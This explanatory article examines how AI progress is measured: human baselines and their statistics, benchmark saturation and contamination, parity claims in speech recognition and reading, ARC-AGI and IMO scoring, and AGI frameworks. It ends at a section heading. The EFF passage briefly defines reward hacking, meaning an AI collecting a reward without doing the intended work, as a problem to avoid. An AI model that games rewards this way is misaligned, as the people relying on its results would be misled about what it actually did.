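# How to Measure Progress in AI Capabilities: Human Parity, Newly Solved Problems and Benchmark Trends

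## What a measure of AI progress is made of

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means establishing what AI systems can do now that earlier ones could not, and using a reference point to judge how large the change is. The three main methods are comparing AI systems with humans, counting the previously unsolved problems that AI systems have solved, and tracking the scores of successive systems on the same test. Their results can seem contradictory even when all of them are true, because each method makes a different comparison.

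### The four parts

A measure of AI progress has four parts: a set of tasks, a scoring rule, a reference point and an inference. The tasks are what the system has to do. The scoring rule turns the system's answers into a number, and the reference point is what that number is compared with to judge whether it is high or low. The inference is the step from "this system got this many tasks right" to "this system has this ability".

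A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school math word problems scored by exact match, so an answer earns credit only if its final result agrees with the answer key. The score is used to infer "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which is how *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability that GSM8K targets. For that paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded the phenomenon, task, metric and claim in each. Interpreting a score also requires a reference point, because a GSM8K score of 91% is neither good nor bad without a comparison. The reference point is not a separate item in the paper's list, and benchmark builders often leave it out too. Only 32.4% of the articles compared results with a human baseline,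 meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

The three families of measure differ in what they compare AI systems with. Claims of human parity compare them with people. Counts of newly solved problems compare them with the limit of human knowledge, so they use open problems, which are questions with no known answer in the published literature at a stated date. Benchmark trends compare them with earlier AI systems and don't require a human baseline.

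### One set of results, four true statements

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Somebody knows the answers to 95 of them, and the other 5 are open problems. The average person solves 60. A panel of people solves 95 if we count a task as solved when any member solves it. An AI model solves 40 tasks at the start of a year and 70 at the end, none of them open problems.

| Reference point | Comparison | What follows |
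|---|---|---|
| The average person | 70 against 60 | The model is above the average person |
| The pooled panel | 70 against 95 | The model is below the panel |
| The model a year earlier | 70 against 40 | The model is up 30 points |
| The limit of human knowledge | 0 of 5 open problems | The model has produced no new knowledge |

The rows can differ even when everyone agrees on every answer. A journalist who reports that AI has overtaken humans and a mathematician who replies that it has discovered nothing can both be looking at the same results.

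Small changes to the numbers make the rows differ more. If the model solved one more task the following year, and that task was an open problem, its score would rise only from 70 to 71, still far below the panel's, but its count of newly solved problems would rise from zero to one. If it instead solved 25 more tasks, all with known answers, it would equal the panel but would still have solved no open problem. A forecaster who extended the year's gain in a straight line would expect 100 out of 100 after another twelve months. The last five points would have to come from problems that no person has solved, and the slope does not reflect this difference in the tasks.

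The rows also differ in how firmly the data support them. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a 70% score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 61 to 79. The lower end is barely above the average person's score of 60, which is itself uncertain, so the data support the 10-point lead over the average person less firmly than the 30-point gain. Benchmark builders seldom do this calculation. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

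### Where the parts fail

*Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes benchmarks as challenges on which AI developers try to improve. A benchmark is therefore both a measuring instrument and a target, and this dual role causes much of the trouble with benchmarks.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates systems. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took a long time to reach that point, but the research organisation Epoch AI now judges it clearly saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that several models can all score above humans and still differ measurably from one another, so it leaves human performance out of its definition of saturation. It divides the gap between the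 best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes an index S = exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

That count of 29 depends heavily on how the noise is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items, rather than the number itself, to keep very large test sets from dominating. For an invented benchmark of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, their formula gives an S of about 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. Using the full 10,000 would make S practically zero. In their sensitivity check, this change mostly preserved the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the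 same saturation category. The index also rises when the best models bunch together at a low score, which the researchers prefer to call stagnation. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore fairly describes how crowded the top of the leaderboards has become, but it is a poor estimate of how many tasks AI has mastered.

Contamination is the presence of test answers, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an example in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. When prompted with a few solved examples and one question, the model answered and then went on to write out other questions from the same test, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8K's test items with answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 when the researchers gave no credit for those items. The original score is therefore not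 a valid measure of reasoning, though 17.21 is only a lower bound, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

Verbatim copies of test items are easy to detect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the term "contamination" to paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such variants in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on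 the other half, whose problems had not appeared in its training in any form. When they used the rate of duplication they estimate for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, the gain on unseen problems was still 10 to 11 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the model had learnt the benchmark's type of problem without getting better at reasoning in general, because scores on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed flat. That inference is shaky, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing yields about 24%, and the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

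The scoring rule involves the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. GSM8K's creators, for instance, gave their model a calculator, so the same test is harder for a model without one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses scores from many benchmarks, notes that results from outside sources generally do not use the same harness for every model. In the invented example, if the model scored 40 without a calculator and 70 with one, an unknown part of the 30-point gain would come from the calculator.

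Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle awkward numbers. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences meant to require common sense. AI systems came to do well on it by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording. He argues that tests made for people are especially prone to this problem because their makers validated them on people. A person who can do one thing can usually do certain others, but an AI system may not share those correlations. For example, computers passed the best chess players in the late 1990s but took another twenty years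 and a different technique to pass the best Go players.

Only 53.4% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues offered any evidence of construct validity. Among benchmarks with a definition of what they measured, 47.8% used a contested one.

### Two early yardsticks

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the first well-known comparison of machines with people. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man, who tries to mislead, and a woman, who tries to help, and has to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

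Turing's imitation game has all four parts. The tasks are whatever the interrogator chooses to ask, from a sonnet to a chess problem. The scoring rule is how often the interrogator identifies the players wrongly, and the reference point is the man's success in the same role. Turing was careful about the inference. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with the game. He also conceded that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, so failure might tell the experimenter nothing, although success would be informative.

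Turing also forecast that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This threshold is fixed, whereas his original criterion depends on how well the man does. If a man fooled the interrogator half the time, a machine that did so 30% of the time would fulfil the forecast but fall well short of parity.

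*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a project of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, tried to cover the whole field in one place. It sorted the literature into problems (categories of task), metrics (ways of testing progress on a problem) and measurements (the score of a particular system at a particular time). It also labelled some problems by how they compare with human ability. "Agi", short for artificial general intelligence, marked what most capable people can do, "super" what only the very best people or organisations can do, and "verysuper" what neither people nor organisations can yet do. In the invented example, the 95 tasks with known answers would divide between "agi" and "super". The five open problems would come closest to "verysuper", though the fit is loose because people may be able to solve a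 problem that nobody has solved yet.

To assign the labels, the compilers had to judge the abilities of people as well as machines. They labelled learning ethics from one's surroundings "agi" because most people manage it. They withheld the label from avoiding reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing what the reward is for) because addiction suggests that people resist this only in part. Eckersley and Nasser called performance relative to humans "a very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one. Their notebook also plotted scores against time, but scores from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, were hard to compare because the questions changed every year. A higher score could mean a better chatbot or easier questions. Their solution was to give each year's questions to the winners of earlier years as well. The project stopped after 2017 and is now an archive.

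### What people want to know

People usually compare AI with humans to ask which work an AI system could take over, and at what standard. The OECD commissioned work on AI and skills to help answer this question, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists it first, as "Can AI do my job?" Most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, while jobs are messy and open-ended, so some newer tests use tasks that are more like paid work. The Remote Labor Index, for example, takes real projects from freelancing platforms and has people grade the AI system's work against a human professional's.

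Counting newly solved problems is a way to test whether AI can discover things that people do not already know. For its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI picks problems with a reasonable chance of requiring what mathematicians would recognise as a new idea, so that any AI solution is worth a closer look.

Forecasters can track trends with a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, to check whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI also wants benchmarks that test AI systems on AI research, whose results could give an early sign that systems are speeding up their own development. These benchmarks would be hard to build because the most important research happens inside a few companies that outsiders cannot easily observe, and a realistic test would need a lot of computing power.

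## How AI is tested against people

Measuring a human baseline is itself an experiment, and its design can shift the result by many points even if the AI system stays the same. The best-known claim of human parity in speech recognition stood for about five months, until another team measured human performance again and got a better score.

### Making a human baseline

The people an AI system is compared with should depend on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would be useless for *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, because outperforming the average adult at this task would show very little. *TasteVal* instead recruited 24 people with research experience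 in the subject of their task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The number of people tested varies widely. *TASE* (2025), a multilingual language test, relies on three native speakers per language, who answered 200 of the 1,000 items in each task. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay consistent when playing a character, has a baseline of 63 people. Its creators used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others, and stopped when a new wave of recruits no longer changed the scores significantly. Both teams defend their samples with statistical tests that found no significant difference. This is weak support because a test with too little data can easily miss a real difference, and a bigger snowball sample still comes from the same social circles.

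People also need a fair chance to do well. Developers work hard to get the best out of a model, so a baseline from rushed or badly paid participants favors the model. *TasteVal* paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts worked with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which was the ability being tested.

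Because people's time is expensive, researchers often give them only part of a test. This is acceptable if the part is a large enough random sample, though a smaller sample makes the human score less certain.

The last choice is how to combine people's answers. Suppose five people take a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each has an 80% chance of getting any question right, and their mistakes are independent.

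| Way of combining | Human score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five | 80% |
| Best individual | about 85%, by luck alone |
| Majority vote on each question | about 94% |
| At least one person is right | 99.97% |

A model that scores 90% beats the mean and the best individual but loses to the majority vote. In practice, people often make the same mistakes, so pooling their answers helps less than it does in this example. *TasteVal* takes the best human attempt at each task, with at least two experts per task, so adding another expert could raise the human baseline but not lower it.

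Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked how well researchers handle these choices. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, drew up a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, and applied it to 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI. When a baseline is poorly documented, readers cannot tell whether poor methods have made the human score wrong.

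*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe the participants and how it recruited them, report their performance statistics, explain how it elicited that performance, and list any differences between the test they took and the one given to the AI system. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

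### When a lead is too small to count

Suppose 20 people take a test and average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model scores 82%. The standard error of the human mean is 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. With only 20 people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors each way, from roughly 75% to 85%. The model's score is well inside this interval, so we can't conclude that the model is better than the average person in the population sampled.

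The researchers would need about 100 people to narrow the interval to 2 points each way. Even then, they would be treating the model's 82% as exact. If the test has 100 questions drawn from a larger pool, the model's score has its own standard error of nearly 4 points.

Scoring above the human average is also a modest achievement. If human scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model 2 points above the mean scores higher than about 58% of people.

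### Speech recognition

In October 2016 Xiong, Droppo and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's speech recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. They used recordings from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. They measured accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

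Researchers had long cited 4% as the human error rate in transcribing speech, but Xiong and colleagues found that the figure went back to a "personal communication" and had no clear source, so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, where one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. One week, the researchers included the test recordings without comment, to measure how often professionals made errors in their ordinary work.

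In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the resulting human error rate of 5.9% looked high. Their contractor chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work. Each listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 times its length transcribing it. A senior colleague then checked the transcripts.

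| Who or what transcribed | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On both Switchboard and CallHome, IBM's system made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers but more than IBM's best transcriber. Microsoft's system had beaten its own transcribers on Switchboard by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 of the test's roughly 21,400 words. Saon and colleagues at IBM attribute the difference between the two companies' human error rates on CallHome to missing words, because their best transcriber left out far fewer than Microsoft's had.

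IBM set a demanding human reference by using the best of three transcribers. After checking, the three averaged a 5.3% error rate on Switchboard, and the weakest, at 5.6%, did slightly worse than IBM's system. On CallHome, all three made fewer errors than either system even before the senior colleague checked their work, so the choice of transcriber doesn't change the result.

How carefully people transcribe explains much of the spread in their error rates. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites an earlier study, on a different set of recordings, in which very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% and quick ones 9.6%. Microsoft's researchers, in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), came to regard the human error rate as variable.

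*Is AI at human parity yet?* (Beaver, 2022) cites a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard that Microsoft reported later in 2017. This equals the rate of IBM's best human transcriber. But Switchboard favours machines. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and that their models are very good at memorising speech patterns from training.

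### Translation and reading

In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed human parity in translating Chinese news into English, based on ratings from human judges who scored sentences one at a time. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then asked professional translators to compare whole documents, and the translators preferred the human versions. Judges who rate sentences separately can miss errors such as a company's name changing from one sentence to the next.

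The same year, AI systems passed the human score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is a stretch of the text. The best systems later led people by 8.3 points on its first version and by 4.1 on its second. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked at where the human scores came from. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

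For the first version of SQuAD, at least three people answered each question. The benchmark's creators treated one person's answer as the human attempt and the others' as the answer key. Under exact matching, people lost credit whenever they highlighted a slightly longer or shorter stretch of text than the others. Declerck and colleagues think this method probably underestimates human performance. The instructions suggested answering five questions every two minutes, and the pay was $9 an hour.

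In 2021, AI systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. By the time of the critique, people ranked eighth on its leaderboard, and the best systems beat them on six tasks. On almost every task, though, the systems took the whole test while people took a small part of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and scored 89.0%, against 92.4% for the best system. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, so the system's lead could be due to which questions people were given.

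Pay and scoring also varied by task. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on six other tasks earned $23.75. Most tasks used a majority vote, but WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, used the mean. The mean is usually a weaker way to combine answers, but it did not change who won, because people stayed ahead on WiC and three other tasks.

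Some of the answer keys were wrong. One passage describes shower gel as an "acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the answer marked correct is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. In another item, "mass of the object" is marked correct as a cause of changes in motion, while "the object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a system trained on similar data can learn patterns that lead to the expected answer without understanding the text.

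Mislabelled items are a wider problem. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people samples from nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social situations. The participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a near-perfect score on that task would therefore disagree with most people.

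Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance on these benchmarks. They also say they have not shown that people are better, since that would need a fair comparison too.

### How pooling moves the bar

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the ARC Prize Foundation, test reasoning with coloured grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports testing 407 members of the public in person for the second version. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved. People and AI systems were both allowed two attempts per task (ARC Prize, 2025).

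Epoch AI gives the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 60%, but at least two people solved each task. The 60% describes a typical person, while a panel that gets credit for a task when any two of its members solve it scores 100%. Chollet and colleagues give further averages of 62%, 66% and 75%, depending on which tasks they include and how they group the attempts. An AI system that scored 70% would be above three of these four averages, but below the highest and 30 points short of the panel.

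The panel's 100% was also guaranteed, because the designers discarded tasks that fewer than two people had solved. This sensibly ensures that every task is possible, but an AI that has to match 100% is held to a standard that few individuals in the study are likely to have met.

*H-ARC* (2024) found much the same on the original ARC-AGI. About ten people recruited online tried each task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The researchers expected that figure to rise if more people tried.

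Pooling raises machines' scores in the same way. In a 2020 competition on the original ARC-AGI, the best program solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one entry. Comparing one program with a pool of people therefore reflects both the difference between people and machines and the effect of having many attempts.

### A score built on human play

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a successor made of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects so that cultural knowledge would not help. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two finished every level.

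The score depends on how many actions the AI system needs compared with a human reference player. If the reference player finishes a level in h actions and the system in a, the score for the level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

*VISTA* (2026) gives this form for the official scorer. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares after capping, which would allow 132% and contradicts the paper's stated maximum of 115%.

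Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs twice as many actions as the reference player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that matches the reference player on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. A further cap prevents very fast play on some levels from making up for levels the system never finished.

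To find h, the designers rank everyone who finished the level by number of actions and take the middle person's count, or that of the slower of the middle two. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed the rule because one lucky early choice could set a standard that good reasoning alone could not meet (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the middle one 14, the change raises the score of a system that needs 20 from 25% to 49%. ARC Prize puts the overall effect of this change and a higher cap on level scores at only half a percentage point.

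The middle person is chosen only from people who completed the level, so they are not a typical member of the public. In the public game bp35, two of 14 players finished, so the reference player for the last level is the slower of those two.

In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 human plays (42%) ended in a complete solution, although the paper's headline claim is that humans can solve 100% of the games. Players had one attempt and at most 30 minutes, so they might have done better with more time. Even so, an AI system that finished every public game as efficiently as the reference players would do better than most of these human attempts.

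### Contests with the best

Contests avoid many of the problems of motivation and training because they attract strong, well-prepared people who badly want to win. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Declerck and colleagues contrast this kind of match with language benchmarks, whose creators often estimate the human level "naively or vaguely". The weakness of a match is that it has few games. Kasparov would have won the match if he had won one of the games he lost.

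The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. Someone has to grade those proofs, so who grades them matters as much as the score.

| Year | AI system | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's | 35 | Former IMO medallists, for OpenAI |
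| 2026 | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's | 42 | The IMO's organisers, according to the companies |
| 2026 | OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Axiom Math's and Moonshot AI's | 42 | AI agents, in an investor's own test |

The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, in *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), notes that much of the press treated all six perfect scores of 2026 as equivalent. Four of the six came from the investor's test, in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the systems, including Anthropic's own. Those four scores need an independent check before they can count as strong evidence.

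Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote) describe stricter conditions. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu also said the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. But neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare the computing power or the number of attempts behind the proofs. The conditions were only partly alike, because a student has one brain and a fixed number of hours.

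Seven of the 666 students in 2026 also scored 42, so the systems tied with the best contestants. "Gold-medal level" is an even less stable reference, because the cut-off changes every year. It was 35 points in 2025, exactly what Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems scored, and 29 in 2026. A score of 35 would have been six points above the 2026 cut-off, although this comparison is rough because the two years had different problems.

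### Performance and competence

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished performance, what someone does on a particular test, from competence, what they are able to do. As Ying and colleagues summarise his argument, a difference in performance may come from how researchers test people and machines rather than from a difference in ability. For example, speech transcribers who can get their error rate down to about 5% may make many more mistakes when working quickly, so outperforming them on a busy day doesn't show that a system is better at recognising speech.

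One reply is that users care about performance. A company that buys transcripts gets what transcribers produce in an ordinary week, which is what Xiong and colleagues set out to measure. If a machine makes fewer errors than they do, the buyer is better off, even if the transcribers could have done better with more time. On this view, Microsoft's 5.9% was a reasonable baseline for a claim about everyday commercial transcription, and IBM's 5.1% was a better one for a claim about human ability.

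Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's doubts and mistakes. They accept that copying human mistakes may be counterproductive for tasks with a right answer, such as proving theorems. They want human-like behaviour mainly when no correct answer exists, as in judgements about humour or morality, or when the aim is to understand human thinking.

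But judging a system by its performance only works when the user's conditions resemble the test's. Beaver reports that commercial speech services had error rates of 14% to 18% on podcasts with native speakers in 2020, and that a 2021 study found averages of 32% to 59% for non-native speakers. Without a human baseline, these figures do not show how far the services were behind people, but they do show that an error rate near 5% on Switchboard was a poor guide to what many customers would get. Microsoft's speech group acknowledged that parity on one benchmark did not mean parity in all situations. Competence is a practical question for a buyer with different speakers or noisier recordings, who has to know what the system can do outside the test.

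## What "human level" means across many abilities and jobs

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who reports that the model beat the human reference for efficient play on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. He considers this effectively human-level performance on that benchmark. Claiming human level in general also requires deciding which people to compare the system with, which abilities count, and how to combine the results.

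### How an average hides a weak ability

Suppose researchers test a series of AI systems on four abilities and scale each score so that the median adult gets 100.

| Year | Knowledge | Mathematics | Vision | Long-term memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 170 | 160 | 110 | 60 | 125 |
| 9 | 190 | 190 | 160 | 100 | 160 |

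If only the average has to pass, AI reaches human level in year 3, when its memory is still less than half as good as the median adult's. It doesn't get there until year 9 if every ability has to pass. But if memory counts for half of the average and the other three abilities share the rest, the year 3 system scores only 80 and the average passes in year 5.

A designer can also cap each ability's score at 100, so that a high score in mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. The year 3 system then averages 80 and the year 5 system 90. A capped average reaches 100 only when every ability does, so it gives the same date for human level as the strict rule. Before then, it makes systems look closer to human level than their weakest ability would suggest.

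*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) formalizes the strict rule. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result in that family, and it reaches a level only if it clears the threshold for every family. This prevents a strong ability from hiding a weak one, but a single faulty test can keep a system from reaching a level for years.

### Percentiles of people

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (better than all humans). A level 1 system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. They rated Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4, each for a single game, but no general system had reached that level.

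"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question. The median adult can't translate Chinese at all, so a system that matches the median Chinese translator is far above the median adult. A general system has to reach the percentile on most cognitive tasks, but not all. The scheme has no fixed list of tasks, so placing a system at a level is partly a matter of opinion. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adopts the levels, says it is hard to pinpoint the stage that language models have reached.

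Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, does fix a list. It names eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning

Two more abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The reference group is the sample described earlier of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so the comparison is now with ordinary people rather than specialists.

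Evaluators would give the system and the people the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. For each faculty, the evaluators would then calculate the percentage of the people that the system outperforms, giving a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues illustrate these profiles with three hypothetical systems and score no real ones. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate for this, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

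They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. The condition is stricter than that description suggests, because few individuals would meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only 1 person in 11 would meet the condition. A system that fell just below the median on one faculty would therefore fail a test that most people also fail.

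### One score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It derives ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

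| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

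A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Three abilities didn't improve. Judged by its weakest ability, GPT-5 was no closer to human level than GPT-4, since both scored zero for storing new memories.

The total is a capped average, so a system can score 100 only by passing everything. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total below 100 can mislead. A system could score 90 with no long-term memory, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is a better argument for looking at the lowest score than for adding the scores up. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

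A score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, so many graduates might score lower. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of people. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The scoring also relies on judgement. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the example questions and the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different totals.

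The choice of abilities has a large effect on the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of CHC theory lists 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. If all 16 counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on those six, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its index of generality, so a system with no such ability could score at most 50%.

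According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an advantage of borrowing a theory from psychology is that AI developers cannot revise it to suit their systems. But the paper adds that whoever applies the theory must still choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and how to treat memory.

The two frameworks differ most on memory. Many AI systems can't store new memories, so they reread long records of past work or search a database instead. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that conceal a missing ability and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, and would test it together with its built-in tools. They concede that web access would turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching, and suggest giving people the same tools. An AI that kept excellent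 notes could therefore do well on memory under Burnell and colleagues' framework but poorly under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

### Scales tied to the world's population

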